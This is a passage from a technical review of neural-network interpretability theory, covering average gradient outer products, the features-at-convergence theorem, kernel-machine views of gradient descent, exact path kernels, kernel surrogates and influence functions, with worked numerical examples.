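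Weight decay removes the imbalance. A penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² subtracts λW_l from dW_l/dt at every layer, so the difference between the two sides of the balance condition shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). Tansley and colleagues show that the distance between the AGOP and (W₁ᵀW₁)^L then shrinks at least as fast, up to a constant that grows with the initial imbalance. Taking the L-th root weakens the guarantee:

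‖AGOP^(1/L) − W₁ᵀW₁‖ = O(e^(−2λt/L))

With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the exponential factor takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value in a two-layer network, and about 115,000 in a five-layer one. Alignment was also slower in deeper networks in experiments with ordinary gradient descent, mini-batches, momentum and Adam, though momentum sped it up. In one network with five linear layers and a final ReLU, the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the matching power of the linear part's AGOP rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. Because the similarity was already high before training, a value of 0.9 is weak evidence that training aligned the two matrices.

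### A ReLU network that no power fits

Tansley and colleagues also give a two-layer ReLU network for which the NFA fails even though the network fits its target exactly. The function is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

with inputs spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. The two hidden units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so W and WᵀW are both the identity matrix. The gradient is (1, 1) where both features are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) where only one is, and (0, 0) where neither is. Each case covers a quarter of the inputs. Averaging the four outer products gives an AGOP of

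¼ × the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)

The AGOP's eigenvalues are ¾ in the direction (1, 1) and ¼ in the direction (1, −1). Raising them to a positive power never makes them equal, so no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW, which is the identity matrix and has equal eigenvalues. The AGOP has nonzero off-diagonal entries because both units are active, and both slopes positive, for a quarter of the inputs, whereas those entries are zero in WᵀW because the units respond to separate features.

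The usual measures of agreement would hardly show this failure. The cosine similarity between the identity matrix and the AGOP is 0.89, or 0.97 with the square root of the AGOP. The Pearson correlation between the entries is exactly 1, because each matrix has one value on the diagonal and another off it. These measures are stricter for larger matrices, but the correlation can still be high despite errors in how the features combine.

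Adding a third hidden unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero restores the match without changing the function. WᵀW then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the NFA holds with a power of 1. Weight decay works against this change because the third unit adds to the penalty without improving the fit.

A match between a network's AGOP and its target's is also a poor guide to accuracy. Adding a constant to a function leaves its AGOP unchanged but can make every prediction wrong. Conversely, an accurate function can have a different AGOP from its target. Tansley and colleagues consider the target x₂ + cos(n²x₁)/n. If n = 10, the function x₂ is within 0.1 of the target everywhere, but it omits the steep cosine term. With x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, the target's mean squared slope is 50 in x₁ and 1 in x₂, so the leading direction of the AGOP is x₁ for the target and x₂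 for the approximation.

### What must hold when training has converged

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an equation that they can prove for non-linear networks. Let W be any weight matrix in the network, hᵢ its input on training example i, and δᵢ the derivative of the loss on that example with respect to Whᵢ. The training loss includes a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖². At a critical point, where the derivative of the penalised loss is zero,

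λW + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

The second term is the average parameter gradient. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns δᵢ into Wᵀδᵢ, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

The equation connects the two kinds of derivative without any assumption about the layers above or below, and it has no power to adjust.

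Taking the diagonal is a further step beyond the theorem as Boix-Adsera and colleagues state it, and it gives a result about a familiar attribution method. For feature k of the layer's input,

Σ_j W_jk² = −(1/λ) × the average over i of h_ik · ∂ℓᵢ/∂h_k

The quantity being averaged is gradient × input, computed for the loss instead of a logit. So at convergence, the squared norm of a feature's weights equals the feature's average gradient × input score on the training set, divided by −λ.

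We can also see this directly by scaling the weights. Increasing all the weights attached to a feature by a small percentage has the same effect on the loss as increasing the feature itself by that percentage. The average score measures this effect. Increasing the weights also raises the penalty, at a rate of λ times the squared norm. At a critical point, the two effects must sum to zero.

The simplest case to check is f(x) = wx with one training example, x = y = 1, a loss of ½(wx − y)² and λ = 0.1. Setting (w − 1) + 0.1w to zero gives w = 0.909, so the squared weight is 0.826. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is (w − 1)w = −0.0826. Multiplying this by x = 1 and dividing by −0.1 gives 0.826, which equals the squared weight.

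With more examples, individual scores can differ from the average. Take the linear model with two training points, (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label 0, and again let λ = 0.1. The weights that minimise the penalised average loss are (0.73, −0.61), and the scores are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on (1, 0) | −0.196 | 0 |
| Score on (1, 1) | 0.089 | −0.074 |
| Average score | −0.054 | −0.037 |
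| Average divided by −λ | 0.535 | 0.372 |
| Squared weight | 0.535 | 0.372 |

A negative score means that slightly increasing the feature would lower the loss. For the first feature, this is true on (1, 0) but not on (1, 1). The average score is never positive, since it equals −λ times a squared norm. If it is zero, all the feature's weights are zero, so the layer ignores the feature on every input. This includes features that are always zero in training, whose initial weights have decayed to zero.

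With squared error, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by the prediction error, so the theorem gives more weight to examples with large remaining errors and none to examples the network fits exactly. An average of ordinary gradient × input maps, which leave out the loss, need not match the squared weights, even at convergence.

### How well the theorem and the ansatz perform

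Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs, using squared error and a weight decay of 0.0001. At the end of training, WᵀW generally correlated more strongly with their formula than with the AGOP. The formula must hold at a critical point, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary training gets close enough to one for the formula to be useful.

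On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two sides of the equation stayed low for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly 1. Boix-Adsera and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much their equation can explain about how features develop. The two sides are not guaranteed to agree in a network whose training stopped early.

They then used the formula in place of the AGOP in a recursive feature machine. This version averaged 85.22% accuracy across 120 tabular datasets, compared with 85.10% for the AGOP version and 83.71% for plain kernel regression. The difference between the two feature-learning methods is too small to favour either. Both also learned modular arithmetic after a delay, as networks do.

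Algebra partly explains this similarity. For kernels that depend only on inner products, the AGOP and a version of the new formula are weighted sums of the same matrices, one for each pair of training examples. Only the coefficients differ, and both sets measure how similar the two examples in a pair are. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the coefficients on the arithmetic task, a linear fit between the two sets accounted for 98.7% of the variation.

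The two formulas can still disagree almost completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case with four features and the target

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

All but one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest have coordinates drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The target's gradient is (0.02x₂, 0.02x₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0) at the common input. The mean squared slope is therefore about 0.0004 in x₁ but only 0.00002 in x₃, so the AGOP ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃ and x₄. But a network that computes the target needs much larger weights for x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times that of x₁x₂. They trained a two-layer network with squared activations on this problem. At convergence, WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with their formula and less than 0.068 with the AGOP.

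Both matrices describe this network accurately. The weights show what it can respond to, including the features that dominate its output on the rare inputs. Someone who looked only at the AGOP would miss those features, because it shows what the network responds to on typical data.

### When weights and average gradients diverge

*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) examines this separation in more ordinary networks. It studies a condition that is weaker than the NFA because it requires only that the AGOP and WᵀW share their eigenvectors. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) satisfies this condition because its WᵀW is the identity matrix, and every vector is an eigenvector of the identity.

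Even this condition depends on how the network implements its function, because scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor changes no output. Take the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with independent Gaussian inputs. Each unit is active half the time, and both are active three-eighths of the time, so the AGOP has rows (1.75, 0.875) and (0.875, 0.5). Its leading eigenvector makes an angle of 27.2° with the x₁ axis. The angle for WᵀW depends on the scaling:

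| Weights for the same function | Leading eigenvector of WᵀW |
|---|---|
| As written, with outgoing weights of 1 | 31.7° |
| First unit's incoming weights tripled, outgoing weight divided by 3 | 6.3° |
| Incoming length equal to outgoing weight for each unit | 27.4° |

The last scaling has the smallest weight penalty of all the scalings. Weight decay therefore brings the weights close to the AGOP in this example, and a power of 0.48 makes the match almost exact. Without weight decay, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared lengths of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors, so the initial scaling can have a lasting effect.

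Nyström also found that the weights and gradients do not necessarily align as the loss falls. In ReLU networks with two, four or six hidden layers, the loss fell by a factor of 1,000, but the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of active units did not decrease. The mismatch between WᵀW and the AGOP was much smaller, though in the middle layers of the deeper networks this was largely because two opposing contributions cancelled. WᵀW and the AGOP can therefore match closely even when the quantities that produce the match disagree substantially.

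Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, reports the opposite case, in which the AGOP improves while the loss does not. Kumar trained a student network to imitate a teacher network that responds to only a few directions of the input, using an idealised version of Muon whose steps stay the same length as the gradient shrinks, provided the gradient's rank does not change. The loss alternated between two levels for thousands of steps. During these oscillations, the leading eigenvectors of the student's AGOP were aligned with the teacher's directions, or still moving towards them, in all 33 configurations.

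Even when this alignment appeared, the student's weights were not always concentrated in the same directions. This can happen when the contributions of different units cancel. For example, when x₁ > |x₂|, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 2x₁, so the AGOP over those inputs involves only x₁, even though half of the squared first-layer weight belongs to x₂. Kumar notes that the experiments do not by themselves contradict the NFA, which relates a network's weights to its own AGOP rather than to the teacher's directions.

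### From an average to a single prediction

Radhakrishnan and colleagues distinguish their approach from saliency maps, which identify patterns in one image, because WᵀW describes the features a network selects across all the data. This limits how well either matrix can explain a particular output. In the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the AGOP gives both features the same importance, but at the input (0.5, −0.5) only the first feature affects the output. The AGOP's diagonal also loses the sign of each slope, so a feature that always raises the output looks the same as one that always lowers it.

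The AGOP partly limits what the gradient can be at a single training example. zᵀ AGOP z is the average squared slope in direction z, so if it is zero, the slope in that direction is zero at every training example. If it is small but positive, at most 1% of the training examples can have a slope more than ten times the root-mean-square value, but those few examples can be the ones that matter. In the case Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed, the AGOP's leading direction is close to (1, 1, 0, 0), but the target's gradient at the rare input (0, 0, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1, 0, 0).

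## Can a prediction be written as a sum over training examples?

Training data attribution describes a trained network by its training examples, whereas average gradients describe it by its features. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of terms, one per training example, and changing the weights changes the output at every input. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) adds up these changes over a whole training run to express a prediction as the untrained network's output plus a contribution from each training example.

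### From the tangent kernel to a sum

Let L be the sum of the losses ℓᵢ on the training examples, and let the weights follow gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇_θ L. Using the sum instead of the average only changes the speed. For a network with one output f(x; θ), write ℓᵢ′ for the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(xᵢ; θ). By the chain rule,

∇_θ L = Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇_θ f(xᵢ)

Now hold a test input x fixed. Its output changes only because the weights do:

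df(x)/dt = ∇_θ f(x) · dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(xᵢ)

The tangent kernel, K_t(x, xᵢ), is the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at x and xᵢ. It measures how much a weight change that raises the output at xᵢ also raises the output at x. If the output at xᵢ is too low, the loss derivative ℓᵢ′ is negative, so training on example i raises the output at x when the kernel is positive and lowers it when the kernel is negative.

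Integrating from the start of training to time T gives

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ_0) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓᵢ′ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

Each term of the sum is one training example's contribution to the prediction. The derivation requires the output to be differentiable in the weights, but it holds for any number of layers of any width.

Domingos then rewrites the sum to look like a kernel machine. The similarity measure is the path kernel, the integral of K_t(x, xᵢ) over training. Dividing an example's contribution by its path kernel gives the coefficient aᵢ, which is minus the average of ℓᵢ′ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel.

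The two-point training run from earlier is an example of this sum. For a linear model wᵀx, the parameter gradient is the input, so the tangent kernel is always xᵀxᵢ. After two steps from zero weights, the coefficients were 0.75 for the point (1, 0) and −0.25 for the point (1, 1).

| Test input | Kernel with (1, 0) | Kernel with (1, 1) | Contributions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 0.5 |
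| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.75 and −0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 and −0.25 | −0.25 |

The point (1, 1) has label 0, and training on it in the second step lowered both weights by 0.25, so it contributes −0.25 to the prediction at (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1. The sum is exact despite the large steps because a linear model's parameter gradients do not depend on its weights.

### Two line integrals

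Integrated Gradients is complete because it integrates a derivative along a path, and the training sum adds up for the same reason:

f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ) = ∫ ∇_x f · dx

f(x; θ_T) − f(x; θ_0) = ∫ ∇_θ f · dθ

| | Integrated Gradients | Training sum |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The input | The weights |
| What stays fixed | The weights | The test input |
| Start of the path | A baseline input | The untrained network |
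| Path | A straight line the user chooses | The route training took |
| Terms | One per feature | One per training example |

Integrated Gradients gets its terms by splitting its integral by coordinate, which in weight space would give a score for each weight. The second integral has a term for each training example only because gradient descent makes every small weight change dθ a sum over examples.

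For the same reason, the training sum depends on more than the finished function. As before, training the linear model on the two points to an exact fit gives the weights (1, −1), whether it starts from (0, 0) or (0, 1). Both starting models output 0 at (1, 0), and both finished models output 1 there. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives both finished models the scores (1, 0). But the two training points contribute 2 and −1 in the first run, and 3 and −2 in the second. The contributions are larger in the second run because the second weight starts at 1 instead of 0, further from its final value of −1.

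Different data can also lead to the same function. Training from zero on (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1 gives the weights (1, −1) again, but now the two examples contribute 1 and 0 to the prediction at (1, 0). Implementation invariance would be the wrong requirement for a training sum, because someone who asks which examples produced a prediction wants an answer that depends on the training run.

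### Why the result is not an ordinary kernel machine

An ordinary kernel machine gives each training example one coefficient for all test inputs. In Domingos's formula, the coefficients are averages weighted by the tangent kernel, which depends on the test input, so they depend on it too. Suppose ℓᵢ′ is −1 in the first half of training and −0.1 in the second. The coefficient is then 1 for a test input whose gradient overlaps with example i's only in the first half, and 0.1 for one whose gradient overlaps only in the second half. Domingos concedes this but replies that the coefficients still play a similar role, since examples to which the loss is more sensitive during training get more weight.

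The coefficient may not exist. If the tangent kernel is 1 for one unit of time and −1 for the next, the path kernel is zero. If ℓᵢ′ is −1 and then −0.5 over the same two intervals, the example contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which cannot be written as a coefficient times zero. The sum over examples is still correct, but it cannot be described as a kernel machine.

As an alternative, Domingos moves ℓᵢ′ inside the integral, which gives every example the coefficient −1. But the resulting weighted version isn't a kernel, because a kernel has to be symmetric and this version uses the loss of only one of its two inputs. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) rejects a similar construction for this reason.

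Weight decay causes a further difficulty, because a penalty on the weights adds a term to the formula that belongs to no example. In the earlier one-weight example, f(x) = wx with x = y = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight settles at 0.909. There, the example still pushes the weight up by 0.091 per unit of time, and the penalty pulls it down equally fast. If training continues for another 100 units, the example's contribution grows by 9.1 and the penalty's term falls by 9.1, while the prediction stays the same. The contributions therefore depend on when training stopped, even if the network had stopped changing long before.

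For this model, the problem goes away if we treat the penalty as shrinking earlier contributions instead of giving it its own term. The example's contribution then settles at 0.909. Both conventions give the right total, so we can't choose between them by checking the total alone.

### Finite steps and the exact path kernel

Domingos's derivation assumes steps small enough for the weights to follow a smooth curve. With larger steps, the parameter gradient at the test input changes during each step, which the formula leaves out. In the earlier network v · ReLU(wx) with v = w = 1, a step of 0.1 along the parameter gradient (1, 1) raised the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.21, a rise of 0.21. The learning rate times the tangent kernel gives a predicted rise of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

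The exact path kernel of Bell and colleagues corrects this error. It keeps each training example's gradient fixed at its value at the start of the step, because gradient descent used that value to compute the step. It averages the test input's gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights. In the example, this average is (1.05, 1.05), and 0.1 × (1.05, 1.05) · (1, 1) = 0.21. In general, for a step from θ_s to θ_{s+1},

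f(x; θ_{s+1}) − f(x; θ_s) = −η Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ_s) · ∫₀¹ ∇_θ f(x; θ_s + α(θ_{s+1} − θ_s)) dα

This is the Integrated Gradients calculation applied to one training step at a time, with weights in place of features and the weights before the step as the baseline. Adding the results for all steps gives an exact sum over training examples.

Bell and colleagues note that the straight line isn't the only valid path between two sets of weights. Changing the weights one at a time gives the same total. It can, however, divide the total differently among the examples. Consider the model

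f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ + abx₃

with a = b = 0 at first. A single step on the examples (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1, can raise a and b to 1. At the test input (0, 0, 1), the output ab rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, each example contributes ½. If a changes before b, the example that raised a contributes 0 and the other contributes 1. The ambiguity disappears as the steps become smaller, because gradient flow leaves no gap between steps for a choice of path.

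An exact sum is easier to obtain than a kernel machine. For a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients, Bell and colleagues need three further conditions:

- The untrained network must give the same output for every input. They achieve this by setting the last layer's weights to zero.
- The loss derivative must stay constant throughout training. Squared error fails, because its derivative shrinks with the error.
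- The kernel must know whether each input is a training or a test input, since it treats their gradients differently. A hidden marker on each input supplies this information.

Cross-entropy meets the second condition if we treat the log-softmax as the network's last layer. The outputs are then log-probabilities and the loss is the negative of the output for the correct class, so its derivative is always −1 for that output and 0 for the rest. The network's errors then affect the kernel instead of the coefficients, and their effect still changes during training. The parameter gradient of a log-probability generally shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so examples that the network already fits contribute little.

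A prediction can be attributed to training examples without the first condition. Bell (2024) drops it in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* and keeps the initial output at x as a separate term, so the sum remains exact.

The method worked in small experiments by Bell and colleagues. They trained a network with one hidden layer to separate three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. When they approximated each integral with 100 integration points, the kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. On handwritten digits, they compared 1, 10 and 200 integration points per step. One point per step, as in Domingos's formula, did not reproduce the network's predictions accurately, so the correction for finite steps matters in practice.

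The kernel values in the cluster experiment depended on more than distance from the test input. Some training points near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than others in their class. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the late phase of training, when only the few examples that the network still gets wrong continue to change the weights.

The calculation requires the weights at every training step and the gradient of every training example at each step. For 60,000 examples and 1,000 full-batch steps, that is 60 million parameter gradients, not counting any computation on the test input.

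### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

Mini-batches are easy to include in a recorded run, since an example contributes only in the steps that use it. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, ask instead what happens on average over all random choices of batches. They prove that the expected output is the initial output plus a sum over examples, with an error that shrinks as the learning rate η does. The form of the sum depends on the optimiser:

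| Optimiser | Change to the sum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | None | Proportional to η |
| Momentum | An example's gradient keeps contributing after its step, with exponentially falling weight | Proportional to η |
| RMSprop | The inner product gives less weight to parameters with large recent gradients | Proportional to η |
| Adam | Both of the above | Proportional to √η |

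Dividing the learning rate by four therefore divides the error bound by four for the first three optimisers, but only by two for Adam. The theorems for RMSprop and Adam also require the settings that control the running averages to approach 1 as the learning rate falls, but practitioners usually keep these settings fixed.

These results are less informative about an individual network than the exact path kernel is, because they describe the average of many possible runs. The proofs also require networks that are smooth in their weights, so Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not rigorously cover ReLU networks, whose weights may cross many kinks during training. The results contribute to attribution mainly by showing how the optimiser changes an example's influence. With momentum, for instance, an example can affect the output even when its own loss derivative is already zero.

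They also use the tangent kernel to identify what training cannot correct. In one experiment, a network with six ReLU units learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. One unit was active only above x = 2, so it never received a gradient. On test inputs above 2, this unit was active with its initial weights, and the test error remained higher than when all six units had been active in training. When the prediction is written as the initial output plus a sum over training examples, this unit contributes only to the initial output.

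Guo and colleagues generalise this in a theorem that the error remaining after training lies close to the functions that the kernel maps to zero. The proof treats the training loss as the squared error over the whole data distribution, so it doesn't account for errors from having only a finite sample.

### What changes in very wide networks

If the tangent kernel stayed fixed during training, the dependence of the coefficients on the test input would disappear. The kernel K₀ would come out of the integral, leaving

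f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ_0) + Σᵢ aᵢ K₀(x, xᵢ),  with aᵢ = −∫₀ᵀ ℓᵢ′ dt

The coefficient of an example would then be the same for every test input. With squared error and an exact fit, one could find the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations, without any record of training. A linear model behaves this way at any size. In the two-point case, the kernel matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the labels (1, 0) give coefficients of 2 and −1, as before.

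Neural networks approach this behaviour as they become infinitely wide, provided that the initial weights and the learning rate scale appropriately with the width. A small model shows why. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j v_j w_j x

with m hidden units and no activation function. Every weight starts at 1 or −1, with v_j = w_j in half the units and v_j = −w_j in the other half, so the initial output is zero. The tangent kernel between x = 1 and itself starts at 2. Solving the gradient flow shows that when training has raised the output at x = 1 to 1, the kernel is 2√(1 + 1/m). That is a rise of 22% for two units, 0.5% for 100 and 0.005% for 10,000. Each unit has to move less when more units share the work.

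Width alone does not keep the kernel constant during training. If the factor in front is 1/m instead of 1/√m, the kernel rises by 41% regardless of the number of units.

In this model, only the size of the kernel changes. In networks with several inputs, training can also change which examples are similar under the kernel, and feature learning appears in the training sum as this change. A fixed kernel prevents feature learning, so the recursive feature machine changes its kernel after every fit.

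Guo and colleagues observed such changes directly. They trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a disk inside it. An input's 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance usually included both classes. When the tangent kernel was used to choose the neighbours instead, they increasingly shared a class as training went on. For ten handwritten digits and ten classes of photographs, high kernel values occurred both within and between classes before training, and mainly within classes afterwards.

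Domingos argued that his theorem casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations, because gradient descent only selects among the gradients of a function fixed in advance. But the path kernel depends on the path that training took, and therefore on the data and labels. The theorem holds whether the tangent kernel changes completely or not at all, so it doesn't show whether a network has learned new features.

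### Kernel surrogates from the final weights

Using the full training path takes so much computation that researchers often compute the tangent kernel only once, from the final weights. A kernel surrogate is a simpler model that uses this kernel to approximate the network. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear classifier to the kernel values, using the network's own training data. Each training example's attribution is its fitted coefficient times its kernel value with the test input, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant term.

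Their kernel sums the inner products of the parameter gradients over all classes, then divides by the lengths of the gradients, so that an input's similarity to itself is always 1. They measured how closely the surrogate followed the network by computing Kendall's τ between the probabilities the two gave to the correct class on test inputs. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of inputs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

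Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. A value of 0.70 means the two models rank about 85% of pairs in the same order. The surrogate's accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of the network's in every case, and within half a point for the larger networks. But two classifiers can be equally accurate while making different mistakes, so Engel and colleagues consider the ranking a better test.

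The choice of kernel made a considerable difference. Engel and colleagues compared several on ResNet-18, a classifier of small photographs, and on BERT, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical:

| Kernel | τ, ResNet-18 | τ, BERT | Time, ResNet-18 | Time, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised tangent kernel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 389 hours | 1,200 hours |
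| The same, with compressed gradients | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| Compressed gradient of the summed logits | 0.41 | 0.72 | 7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Tangent kernel without normalisation | 0.66 | 0.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Last-layer activations only | 0.63 | 0.52 | not reported | not reported |

Compression multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it to 10,240 numbers while roughly preserving inner products. This made the calculation at least hundreds of times faster, with little loss of agreement.

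Engel and colleagues also tested whether the kernel could trace a behaviour to the training examples that caused it. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the training photographs and changed their labels to one target class. The trained network assigned test photographs with a yellow square to that class. The researchers flagged a test photograph if at least three of its five most similar training examples had the square. When they measured similarity with the normalised tangent kernel, they flagged every altered test photograph, and 99.99% of the flagged photographs were altered. With last-layer activations, they flagged only half of the altered photographs, and almost all of the photographs they flagged were unaltered.

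The surrogate matched this network less closely, with a τ of 0.64 on clean photographs and 0.57 on altered ones. A kernel can therefore find the relevant examples even when the surrogate built on it approximates the network only moderately well.

In these surrogates, no small group of training examples dominated a prediction. Engel and colleagues warn that showing a user only the few examples with the highest scores can therefore mislead. They also found that how widely influence is spread across examples depends partly on normalisation, so the spread may not reflect how much each example influenced the network during training.

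Even a surrogate that matched the network perfectly would not recover the training sum, because it contains no information about the path taken during training. For example, the linear models that started from (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same final tangent kernel, so a surrogate gives them identical attributions, although their training sums differ.

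## How well do training-based explanations predict retraining?

People who ask which training examples produced a prediction often want to know what would have happened without them. For example, would the network still have mistaken this sheep for a cow if the developers had left out one mislabelled photograph? Leave-one-out retraining tests this directly by removing the example, training again and comparing the outputs. This takes a whole training run for each example, so researchers try to predict the result from derivatives.

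### Past contributions are not effects

Subtracting an example's term from the training sum does not give the prediction of a network trained without that example. In the two-point linear model trained from zero to an exact fit, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) contribute 2 and −1 to the prediction of 1 at (1, 0). Subtracting the −1 suggests that a model trained without (1, 1) would predict 2, but retraining gives 1. Without the second point lowering the prediction, the error on the first point reaches zero once that point has contributed 1. Removing an example changes the network's errors on the other examples at every later step, which changes their contributions too.

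TracIn, an early method for training data attribution, uses a sum of this kind. For each step that used a given training example, it multiplies the learning rate by the inner product of the parameter gradients of the loss on that example and the loss on the test example. The practical version does this only at a few saved checkpoints. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) object in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* that TracIn lacks a connection to counterfactuals.

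### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and they use only the finished model. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and add (ε/N)ℓ_m(θ), where ℓ_m is the loss on example m. Setting ε to −1 removes the example. If θ(ε) is the optimum of this new objective, the derivative there is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇ℓ_m(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

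H · dθ/dε + (1/N) ∇ℓ_m = 0,  so  dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓ_m

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Following this slope in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1 predicts how removing the example changes an output:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/N) ∇_θ f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m

Without H⁻¹, this would be an inner product of two parameter gradients, as in TracIn. The inverse Hessian accounts for the effect of the other examples. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, even a small change in the weights would raise the loss on those examples considerably, so removing one example moves the weights very little.

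*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the derivation's assumptions: a unique optimum exists, training has reached it, and neither the order of the examples nor the choice of optimiser matters. Deep networks generally violate all of these assumptions. Training in stages is a particular problem, because the final weights may no longer be optimal for data from the first stage.

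The two-point model shows how an influence function's prediction can fail without a unique optimum. The model fits (1, 1) exactly, so ∇ℓ_m is zero and the influence function predicts that removing the point changes nothing. This is correct if the point is only down-weighted, because the best weights stay at (1, −1) as long as the point remains in the loss. But once the point is removed, the data no longer determine the second weight, so the result depends on the initial weights. The output for the input (0, 1) changes from −1 to 0 if training starts from weights (0, 0), and to 1 if it starts from weights (0, 1).

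In practice, people calculate the gradients at whatever weights training ended with. They also replace the Hessian H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to H that never has negative curvature, and λ here is a small damping constant that makes the sum invertible. For a large network, G is too big to store, so a common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and stores a compact form of its curvature.

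### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation drops the optimum and differentiates the run itself. Give example m the weight 1 + ε in every update that uses it, and let r_t be the derivative of the weights at step t with respect to ε. Then

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t − (η/B) ∇ℓ_m(θ_t)

where H_t is the Hessian of the batch's loss and B is the batch size. The last term appears only when the batch contains the example. Each use of the example nudges the weights, and every later step multiplies the nudge by I − ηH_t. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps shrink a nudge to 35% of its size in a direction of curvature 1. In a direction with no curvature, the nudge stays as it was. The method therefore takes account of when the network saw an example and of how long training went on, but a straightforward implementation has to store the weights from every step. When Bae and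 colleagues wrote, the largest network they knew of that anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters.

Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each one. The nudges in a segment of K steps then form a geometric series. In a direction of curvature σ, the series multiplies the example's gradient by approximately

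F(σ) = (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

If σ is large, F is about 1/σ, as in an influence function. If σ is small, F is about ηK, which counts every nudge in full, as TracIn does. For ηK = 10, F is 1.0 at σ = 1 and 9.5 at σ = 0.01, where an undamped inverse would give 100. Each later segment then multiplies the result by exp(−ηKσ), with its own values of η, K and σ. Bae and colleagues point out that F is close to 1/(σ + 1/(ηK)), so a damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with one segment, and the length of training sets the damping constant. They used six checkpoints, so the calculation took about six times as much computation as an influence function.

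A model with a single weight w, which it outputs for every input, is enough to compare all these methods. Of 100 training examples, one has label 100 and the others have label 0. Training minimizes half the squared error, averaged over the examples, using full-batch gradient descent from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The weight approaches 1. Without the example labeled 100, it would stay at 0, so the true effect of that example is the entire value of w.

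| Fall in output from removing the odd example | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Sum of past contributions | 1.00 | 9.91 |
| Influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SOURCE, one segment | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Unrolled differentiation | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The sum keeps growing because the odd example keeps raising the weight by about 0.1 per step while the other 99 bring it back down. The influence function overstates the effect by half after ten steps, but is accurate once training has converged.

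### How researchers score the predictions

Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes a network less than a new random seed does, so researchers mostly test attribution methods on groups. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test example, it works as follows:

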